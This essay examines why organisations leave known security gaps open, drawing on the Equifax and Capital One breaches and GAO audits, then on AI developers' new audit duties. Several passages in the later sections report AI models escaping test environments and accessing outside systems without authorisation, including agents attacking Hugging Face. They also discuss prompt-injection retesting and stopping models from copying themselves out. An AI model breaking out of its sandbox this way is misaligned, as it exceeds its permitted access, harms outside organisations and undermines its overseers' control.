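An organisation can know about a control gap for years without closing it. Studies that count breaches rarely show this, because they record what attackers did without covering what the victim already knew. Investigations into the breaches at Equifax and Capital One are more useful because they describe what each company's internal auditors had done beforehand and how managers responded. US government auditors also count the recommendations that federal agencies have not yet carried out.

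### What Equifax's auditors found in 2015

In 2017, intruders stole the personal information of 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that sells records of people's borrowing to lenders. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, open-source software behind the website where consumers disputed errors in their records. The flaw was known and a fix was already available.

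In October 2015, Equifax's internal auditors had examined how well the company installed such fixes, known as patches. They found more than 1,000 known vulnerabilities on systems that outsiders could reach and more than 7,500 on internal ones, most of them over 90 days old. A later US Senate subcommittee report on the breach puts the share of external vulnerabilities over 90 days old at 75% in one place and 65% in another. Even at 65%, outsiders could have reached at least 650 known vulnerabilities for three months or more.

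According to the subcommittee, Equifax did not audit its patching again before the breach, and several of the problems from 2015 remained. Staff may well have fixed many of the 8,500 vulnerabilities, but without a second audit, no independent reviewer could say how many. An auditor who followed the finding until a test confirmed the repair would have returned to these systems in 2016.

Equifax's policy gave staff 48 hours to patch a critical vulnerability. In March 2017, the US government warned companies about a flaw in Apache Struts, and Equifax's security staff passed the warning on. But the company still hadn't patched the flaw in mid-May, when intruders began stealing data through it, and didn't notice them until the end of July.

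The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach* quotes the subcommittee's conclusion that the company's shortcomings were "long-standing". Mark Begor, who became chief executive after the breach, disputed the findings, telling the subcommittee that a breach doesn't prove a company had no security programme or failed to take security seriously. That is true, and Equifax evidently had a programme, with a patching policy and auditors who tested it. But the subcommittee had evidence of neglect besides the breach, because those auditors had recorded the backlog long before.

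### Who wrote the rules and who carried them out

Republican staff on the US House Oversight Committee investigated Equifax separately and put much more weight on its structure. The committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises their conclusions. They found that the company had no clear lines of authority in its IT management, which led to an "execution gap" between writing IT policy and putting it into practice.

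*Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how Equifax divided responsibility for security. The chief security officer and her staff designed the rules, and the IT department, under the CIO, had to carry them out. She had no direct authority over IT staff and reported to the chief legal officer instead of the CIO. If IT missed a patching deadline, she could complain to her manager, who could complain to the CIO, but probably only the chief executive could give orders to both sides.

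According to SANS Institute's *The Congressional Report on Equifax Hack*, Equifax's security chief had reported to the CIO about ten years earlier, until personal conflicts between the two led the company to move security under the legal department. Equifax kept security there even after other people took over both jobs.

Equifax also left it unclear who was responsible for each system. It relied on employees to volunteer as system owners, and House investigators said patching worked "on the honor system". If a server had no volunteer, nobody was accountable for patching it on time. Equifax also had no complete inventory of its systems and had refused several internal requests to fund one. Two commercial scanning tools searched for the Struts flaw after it became public, and both missed it.

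Equifax had also let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important domains. One of the expired certificates belonged to a device that inspected network traffic, so the device did not work for 19 months. Staff detected the intrusion soon after they renewed that certificate. The website where the attackers got in could reach more than 40 internal databases, although it needed only three.

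### Equifax's objections

Equifax said the House report contained "significant inaccuracies" and disagreed with many of its factual findings. CyberScoop's *House panel* lists some of the company's examples:

- The report mentioned a settlement with state attorneys general that had not happened.
- It dated the disputes website to the 1970s, though the company had built it more recently.
- It claimed that Equifax had not disclosed cybersecurity risks to investors before the breach, which the company said was wrong.

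The company also complained that the committee had not given it enough time to review a highly technical report of about 100 pages, after almost 15 months of cooperation. These are reasonable complaints, and the mistakes about the settlement and the website suggest that the investigators were careless in places. However, none of the examples concerns the split between security and IT.

The evidence for the split is fairly good but has limits. The investigators reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and met many current and former employees, but they held transcribed interviews with only three people, all former staff directly involved with IT. People who leave a company after a disaster may have reasons to blame the way others organised the company. House Democrats issued a separate report that focused on new laws.

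### Whether the split caused the breach

The split made it harder for Equifax's security chief to correct the IT department's failures, but the department could still have corrected them itself. IT staff knew about the 48-hour rule, and the CIO could have enforced it and appointed an owner for every server, whoever the security chief reported to. SANS therefore goes too far in considering the split the ultimate reason that Equifax failed to patch the flaw and took so long to notice the intruders.

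It is unclear whether Equifax should have put security under its CIO. The US Office of Personnel Management did so with its security officers, and the CIO's own office then let the authorisation of several systems lapse. After its breach, Equifax instead gave its new security chief, Jamil Farshchi, direct access to the chief executive and the board, according to Axios' *Equifax's new head of cyber enjoys direct line to CEO, board* (2018). Security and IT therefore remained separate, but the person who wrote the rules could now report a missed deadline to someone with authority over the people who had missed it.

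Axios adds that roughly a third or more of security chiefs at the time did not report to a chief executive or board, though studies differed. Most reported to a CIO or another executive lower down. An organisation with this structure could get much of the benefit of Equifax's change without altering reporting lines, by giving its security chief a written right to take overdue findings to the chief executive.

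### Capital One's move to the cloud

Follow-up can also fail because auditors overlook gaps or don't explain their importance, as happened at Capital One, a large American bank. Around 2015, the bank began moving its IT operations to the public cloud (computers rented from another company). In 2019, it discovered that a hacker had stolen the personal information of about 100 million people in the United States.

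In its *Consent Order* (2020), the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that Capital One had not established effective ways to assess the risks before the move. It also found that the bank had failed to design and implement some network controls properly, lacked adequate controls against data loss, and had not dealt effectively with security alerts. Capital One agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

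Internal audit failed to identify "numerous control weaknesses and gaps" in the cloud and did not report effectively to the board's audit committee on the weaknesses it did identify. The board failed to take effective action to hold managers accountable over certain concerns that the auditors raised. A better list of findings would have helped only with the last two problems, because it would not have included the gaps that the auditors missed.

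The OCC (2020) fined the bank $80 million, citing both the poor risk assessment and the failure to correct the deficiencies "in a timely manner". Its order also required the bank to produce plans for improving follow-up, under which Capital One had to:

- list the relevant controls in its cloud systems, and test them under a plan that matched the list
- track and repair each control gap, or have it properly approved as a risk acceptance
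- make managers explain why important risks in the cloud remained open
- tell the audit committee about late or ineffective repairs
- check whether its auditors had the right expertise and training.

The OCC gave the bank 60 days to write an overall action plan and 90 days for most of the detailed ones. It did not set a date for closing every gap, but the bank had to propose reasonable timelines and name the people responsible. The bank could not make a material change to the plan, such as moving an important deadline, without the regulator's agreement. The board had to verify that the corrections worked, and a committee of mostly outside directors had to report on progress every quarter.

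The OCC's order mainly required Capital One to improve its risk assessment, testing, reporting and accountability. It did not require the bank to centralise its security or give more power to its divisions. Bank regulators commonly ask for such improvements, so the order is not strong evidence that structure was irrelevant. It does suggest that an organisation can make major improvements to its follow-up without reorganising first.

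The OCC ended its order on 31 August 2022, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Federal Reserve ended its separate order ten months later, according to Banking Dive. The regulators were evidently satisfied, but that is little evidence of how quickly the bank had closed individual gaps. The order doesn't give the number, age or severity of the gaps, so it is impossible to compare Capital One's backlog with Equifax's.

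### What the cloud can and cannot show about AI

A company adopting AI could easily repeat Capital One's mistakes. It might move customer service to AI agents before anyone has assessed the risks, while its auditors continue to test the old system. The audit reports could look reassuring because they did not cover the agents. The OCC's order is a useful model because it required a comprehensive risk assessment before any material change to the bank's technology, and a comparison of what the auditors covered with what the regulator had criticised.

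The case also supports training auditors before a new system becomes essential. The OCC required Capital One to assess its auditors' expertise, so it probably saw their lack of cloud knowledge as at least part of the problem, though it did not say that this was why they missed the gaps.

The comparison has important limits. The cloud weaknesses were mostly in familiar controls, such as network edge protection and alert handling, which engineers know how to repair, whereas a weakness in a model may have no complete fix. The order allows for risk acceptance, but a company could accept many AI risks, and its board would then need to know the combined risk.

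Repairs to AI are also harder to retest. A wrong file permission will normally let an auditor open a forbidden file every time, but a prompt injection may work only occasionally. Suppose a hidden instruction succeeds against an AI assistant in 2% of attempts, and the team's repair makes no difference. If each attempt is independent, an auditor who repeats the attack ten times has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no successes and wrongly closing the finding. The auditor would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

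A move to the cloud is a large project that a board can see coming, but an AI supplier may replace the model behind a product overnight, which could reopen a gap that the auditors closed a month earlier. A company can't ask its board to approve a full risk assessment for each of these changes, so it needs a rule for which ones require a new test. Capital One's experience can't show what that rule should be, or whether a separate AI programme would apply it better than a general one.

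### Open recommendations in the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 1,610 cybersecurity recommendations in public reports between 2010 and May 2024. GAO (2024) found that agencies had implemented 1,043 of them, leaving 567, or about 35%, still open.

Like any closure rate, that percentage doesn't show how long the open items have been open. A recommendation is also often much larger than a single control gap. Fixing one account's permissions might take an hour, but completing a department's first full cybersecurity risk assessment could take a year or more.

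The count also covers only public reports, and some recommendations are too sensitive to publish. In January 2026, the State Department's CIO was responsible for 95 open recommendations on cybersecurity and IT management, 71 of them sensitive, according to GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO counted 30 in its report of the same title on NASA. The lower figure doesn't show that NASA is better at fixing problems, because GAO may have made fewer recommendations to it.

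Some open recommendations concern the central oversight that a single security programme should provide. GAO has asked the State Department to maintain a department-wide view of its most significant cybersecurity risks, and NASA to prepare an organisation-wide risk assessment. An agency can evidently have the single programme that FISMA requires while its leaders lack a complete picture of the risks.

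A count of open recommendations can be misleading. In May 2025, the Department of Homeland Security had 39 priority recommendations from GAO, covering cybersecurity, disaster response, immigration and other subjects. By July 2026, the department had implemented five, and GAO had closed two more because they were no longer valid. GAO then added seven, which brought the total back to 39, according to its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Comparing only the totals would miss the five implemented recommendations, while treating all seven closures as completed work would overstate the department's progress.

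### Two overdue vulnerabilities at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs' policy is to repair high-risk vulnerabilities within 60 days. In July 2025, GAO found that the department had left two of them unrepaired for 17 to 21 months, about nine to eleven times the limit, even though plans for the repairs existed.

The department's inspector general had already recommended that it track and update its remediation plans. The inspector general had also asked for a better process for handling vulnerabilities that staff can't fix in time, including controls to lower the risk in the meantime. By July 2025 the department had implemented neither recommendation.

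Two vulnerabilities are a very small sample, and the department's systems are unusually large and varied. There may have been a good technical reason for the delay.

GAO can criticise such delays publicly and report them to Congress, but it can't fine an agency or order repairs, whereas the OCC could do both at Capital One. "Independent oversight" can therefore mean very different amounts of power. The problems were different, so the bank's two years under the order don't show that fines work faster than public criticism.

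### Relations between auditors and security staff

There is little research on what speeds up repairs, and the most relevant work concerns how well internal auditors and security staff get on. In *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions on information security outcomes*, Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2018) found that organisations with better relations between the two groups reported more control weaknesses and more cases of non-compliance. These organisations also detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents had caused serious harm.

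The researchers treat higher numbers of weaknesses and incidents as signs of better detection, which makes sense if security staff who trust the auditors are more willing to show them problems. A company whose audit findings suddenly increase may therefore be getting better at finding problems, and a board that punishes managers for every new finding could discourage them from reporting any.

Relations were better where senior managers supported security and where the CISO did not report to the IT department. This is further evidence against putting security back under the CIO as a solution to Equifax's problem. A CISO outside IT can discuss IT's failures with auditors without criticising their own manager.

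However, the study measured what organisations found, not how long they took to fix it. Friendly auditors might help managers understand a problem and fix it sooner, or they might grant extensions too readily. To find out, researchers would need to know when each finding was opened, how severe it was and when a test confirmed the fix. They would need this from many organisations, including those that never suffered a breach. They could then check whether repairs sped up more at companies that changed their reporting lines than at companies that only introduced stricter deadlines or retests.

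### How much was due to structure

Without such a study, the best available method is to ask of each known failure what would probably have prevented it. The answers in this table are judgements, not the investigators' findings.

| Failure | Would clearer authority have helped? | What follow-up was missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody clearly owned some of Equifax's systems | Yes, a senior executive could have appointed owners | A regular report of systems without an owner |
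| Equifax did not repeat its 2015 patching audit | Only a little, because auditors could have returned under any structure | A retest, and a report to the board on what remained open |
| An Equifax monitoring device did not work for 19 months | Perhaps, if it was unclear who should renew the certificate | An alert before the certificate expired, and a test of the device |
| Capital One's auditors missed gaps in the cloud | Probably not | A complete list of controls and auditors able to test them |
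| Capital One's board did not hold managers accountable | No, because the board already had the authority | Consequences for managers who left serious gaps open |
| Veterans Affairs greatly exceeded its 60-day limit | Unclear | Escalation on day 61 and a mitigating control |

Structure seems to explain a large part of Equifax's failure but much less of Capital One's. At Equifax, unclear ownership and split authority let each side leave the work to the other. Even there, a second audit in 2016 would probably have shown that the patching process still didn't work, whoever was in charge of it. The chief executive would then have had another year to appoint owners and pay for an inventory.

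A lack of deadlines explains little of why known gaps stayed open. Equifax allowed 48 hours for critical patches and Veterans Affairs allowed 60 days for high-risk vulnerabilities, but neither limit ensured a repair. Both organisations needed someone to notice when a deadline had passed and act. Poor follow-up therefore looks like a more common problem in these cases than poor structure, and retests and consequences for missed deadlines matter more than setting a date.

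This conclusion is based on a few organisations that investigators examined because something had gone wrong. Other companies may have the same split as Equifax and still patch their systems on time. Some may never retest anything and have been lucky so far. Structure and follow-up are also hard to separate completely, because a consequence works only if someone has the authority to impose it.

An organisation can reduce its dependence on that person by making the consequence automatic. For example, an AI company could give each service account that reads model weights an expiry date, and bring that date forward to the repair deadline when an auditor finds a serious gap. If the deadline passed without a successful retest, the account would stop working unless a named executive signed an extension. The team would then need permission to leave the gap open, whereas at Equifax a gap could stay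 open because nobody acted. The company would need to try this on less important accounts first, because a sudden loss of access could shut down a product that customers rely on.

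## What outside auditors and AI laws ask of developers

After the breach at Capital One, a regulator could make the bank's managers explain why important risks remained unresolved. Some AI developers are now taking on similar duties. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. California, New York and the European Union regulate the documents in which developers explain how they manage their worst risks.

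These requirements push developers to decide who is responsible for their controls. They put much less pressure on developers to adopt a single security programme, partly because many of the new duties concern safety rather than security.

### Safety duties and security duties

A safety duty is meant to stop a model from causing serious harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. A security duty protects the developer's models and systems from thieves, intruders and careless employees. Many developers cover both in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) expect a good framework to include security controls that prevent people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself to outside systems. They also expect safeguards against misuse,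 such as filters on a model's answers.

The word "cybersecurity" can refer to testing what a model can do or to protecting the developer's own systems. The White House accord includes it among the areas in which developers monitor their models' abilities, which would cover testing whether a model can break into a network. The Illinois law requires a developer's framework to address cybersecurity alongside internal governance, and there the word presumably refers to the developer's own defences. A company that gave both duties to its CISO because they share a name might find that nobody in the department knew how to test a model's hacking ability.

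Some duties require both AI researchers and security staff. For example, if a developer has to keep its models from breaking into other systems, researchers can study whether a model tries to, but the security team has to build a network that stops it.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that it asks of companies developing the most advanced models:

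1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
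4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also has to ensure that problems get fixed.

This gives an auditor's findings a clear route to the board, much like the escalation path in internal audit standards. The accord makes a team and a committee responsible rather than a single executive, so a developer could satisfy it with one programme or several. However, the committee's job would be much easier if one person could tell it which findings were overdue across the company.

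The four layers don't cover risk acceptance or the protection of model weights from theft. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the internal team must ensure that "any issues are remediated". Some weaknesses in models have no known fix, so in practice each company will need a rule for who may decide to leave one unfixed.

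The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team, bring in an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for introducing technical controls |
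| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to convene the independent board committee |

The companies have promised to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the audits are due. An auditor who helped to write those standards in the meantime would later be judging their own work. The board committees are due to review compliance by the same day as the standards, so at their first meeting they may be able to confirm only that the team, the auditor and the standards exist. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

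The deadline for the committee to meet is also less firm than the deadline for hiring an auditor. The companies agreed to hire an auditor but only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Everything in the accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

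Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the report is right, a board committee that heard directly from the people running the controls might have learned of the concerns in time to act, but only if staff felt free to report them and the committee was willing to delay a test.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

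The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

Each of these developers must publish a framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires the framework to address, among other subjects, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using a model inside the company. Covering internal use matters for security because OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face.

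The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the law on frameworks. The report must describe where the developer complies and where it doesn't, and make recommendations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). MS Law Group, describing the bill before the governor signed it, wrote that auditors must also evaluate whether internal controls are working and whether there are material gaps. Developers would publish a summary of the audit and give regulators a redacted version.

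Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a move from documenting how a company manages AI risk to demonstrating that its processes "are actually operating as intended". An audit therefore has to include someone trying to open the weights, as well as a review of the policy on who may open them.

Illinois makes some of an auditor's results public, which could embarrass a developer into fixing problems. Under the accord, the results go to a board committee that is responsible for the fixes, but outsiders may never learn what the auditor found. A developer subject to both sets of rules should use a single record of each finding for both. Otherwise, its board and the public might see different accounts of the same gap.

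The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that needs an audit, those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. The fines alone are unlikely to make a large developer spend heavily on security, so publication may matter more. The revenue threshold also leaves out young companies whose models are worth stealing but whose sales are small.

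### California, New York and the EU

The Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer can therefore expect similar security and governance requirements in all three states. But Illinois also requires an audit, and Latham & Watkins find no equivalent requirement in the California or New York law.

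SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover models used only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues write that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Fining developers for breaking their own commitments gives them an incentive to promise little. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to protect its weights "as appropriate" than a promise to let only six engineers read them.

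*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The approach is meant to produce the evidence that lawmakers need for later rules. It is a reasonable way to begin when the technology is changing quickly, but it depends on someone having the skill to verify the claims. *Trust but Verify* says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

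New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in The Paypers. A company subject to both laws can't spend a week deciding whether its safety team or its security team is responsible for an incident.

The European Union's AI Act puts legal obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses "systemic risks". Providers can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, requires them to give the EU AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. The office can compare the framework with those criteria, whereas under SB 53 the public also sees developers' frameworks.

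| Measure | Must developers hire an outside auditor? | Who receives the results or the framework |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, but the promise is voluntary | The board committee receives the auditors' reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The public and regulators |
| California SB 53 | No | The public receives the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The public receives the framework |
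| EU code of practice | The main duty described here is to supply a framework | The EU AI Office receives the framework |

The Illinois, California and New York laws overlap, which gives developers a practical reason to combine their compliance work. If a separate team handled each state, the three might describe the same access rule differently, and a regulator could ask which description was true. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to use the time before 2028 to work out how to integrate their Illinois programme with any they have for California and New York.

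The new rules favour central reporting more than central control, because a developer can comply with them without centralising its security programme. A single office could write every framework and file every incident report while the research division still decided who could read its model weights. The office would need accurate information from that division but no authority over it.

### What an audit's scope can leave out

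An accurate audit can still give a misleading picture of a company, because the auditor reports only on what is in scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even though the major risks were outside the scope. The warning is sound, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has an interest in stricter rules for auditors.

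An audit of only the products that customers use would not have covered the test environments involved in recent incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments.

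Suppose a developer hires an auditor to examine its "customer-facing AI service". The auditor tests 60 controls and finds that 57 of them, or 95%, work. Another 40 controls protect the research cluster, the unreleased weights and the environment where the developer tests new models' hacking ability, and half of those don't work. Across all 100 controls, the pass rate is 77%, and most of the failures are where an incident would probably do the most harm. The published report would be correct about the customer service but would leave out the other 40 controls.

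An audit can also miss a weakness that involves systems both inside and outside its scope. In the earlier service account example, the customer application would be in scope but the store of unreleased weights would not. The auditor might confirm that the application could load the models it needed, but not check what else its account could read.

A narrow audit is sometimes sensible. It costs less, and a customer who only wants to know whether a chatbot keeps conversations private doesn't need an inspection of the research cluster. A company may also want to try an audit on one division first, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover a single part of an organisation. But a narrow audit can mislead readers who don't know what the auditor excluded. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and important findings clearly, so that readers know how far to trust them.

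The auditor's standard can narrow an audit as much as the list of systems it covers. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer complies with the part of the law on frameworks, and much of what the developer must comply with is in a framework it wrote itself. A developer that promised strict control over its weights but broke one of its own rules could therefore look worse than a competitor that promised little and did what it promised.

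Audits also go out of date, since a developer might replace a model a month after its annual audit. Desai describes a newer service from the accountancy body AICPA and the certification company AIUC that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly testing is still slow for a system that changes every week, but a fault that appeared just after a test would go unnoticed for about three months instead of a year.

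A single inventory of systems is the best protection against an audit with an unsuitable scope. The board can compare the auditor's list with the company's full list and ask why any system was left out. If safety and security have separate programmes that each commission an audit, both may leave out the evaluation environment. The safety team may exclude it because it is a computer network, and the security team because it is a research tool. The two programmes could avoid this by agreeing on one list, and they would not have to merge to do so.

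### What developers' frameworks promise

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process.

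Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best competitor's practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Governance had the widest gap between what companies typically promised and the best practices among them. The median score was 20%, but a company that combined those best practices would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, governance should be one of the easier things to improve.

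Companies scored especially poorly on central responsibility. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit involvement. The assessment also covered board oversight, which counts towards the low overall median for governance.

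Many frameworks also didn't make clear who had the final decision or who could veto it. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, which makes their promises hard for an auditor to test.

These scores are based on what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Microsoft has a CISO, a council of deputies and regular briefings for its directors, yet scored only 25% on the executive post. The criterion concerned risk from advanced AI, and the assessors looked only at the company's framework. A framework might omit an excellent internal audit department or describe a powerful risk officer whom everyone ignores.

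Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. Their benchmark is demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The figures are a year old, and California's law has since come into force. They strongly suggest that outsiders couldn't tell from the frameworks who was accountable, but they are poor evidence about whether anyone was.

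Vague commitments may cause trouble in an Illinois audit because, as Stelling and colleagues conclude, it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. Developers have until 2028 to replace them with commitments an auditor can check. The law also requires developers to address internal governance, which gives them a reason to name the people responsible.

### Too few standards and qualified auditors

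The July 2026 agenda for AI security treats auditing as still lacking basic tools. The experts who ranked its priorities placed the development of protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Gekker and colleagues want these protocols and accompanying tools to let auditors check the security of AI companies and systems methodically. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker, came second for cost-effectiveness. The two proposals complement each other because an audit can show that a developer has the controls it claims, and a red team can show whether a capable attacker would get past them.

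The agenda also calls for technical standards that set measurable security baselines. Without them, two auditors might examine the same stored model weights and disagree about whether they were adequately protected, even if neither made a mistake.

The authors' conflict of interest matters more here than in most of the agenda. They disclose that Irregular, which employs three of them, could profit from the auditing and red-teaming proposals. But people with other interests describe the same shortage. *Trust but Verify* makes a similar point about California, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law needs.

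The shortage is partly due to how few people have both technical and auditing skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A firm could put both kinds of specialist on one team, but there are so few technical experts that the best-qualified evaluators may already have advised the developer on its controls, which would create a conflict of interest.

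Desai objects mainly that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Illinois has dealt with some of this. Lawmakers amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, so a company that would be audited had some influence on the audits' terms. Such influence is normal in lawmaking, and Anthropic may well have known best which requirements were workable.

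Developers could lower the risk of a weak audit by letting the board committee choose the auditor and approve the scope. If the head of research chose instead, an auditor who wanted next year's contract would have a reason to avoid examining the research cluster. The auditor should also report any dispute over a finding directly to the committee, before managers can soften it.

Microsoft, which is not one of the six signatories, doubts that private audits are enough for the most advanced models. Its policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) recommends combining companies' own evaluations with assessments by qualified third parties and compulsory government testing before release. Governments have sensitive information about threats that private auditors may lack, so their tests could reveal dangers that others miss. But testing what a model can do is mainly a safety measure, and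 it would not reveal that a forgotten service account could read every unreleased model. Developers would still need someone to audit their ordinary security controls.
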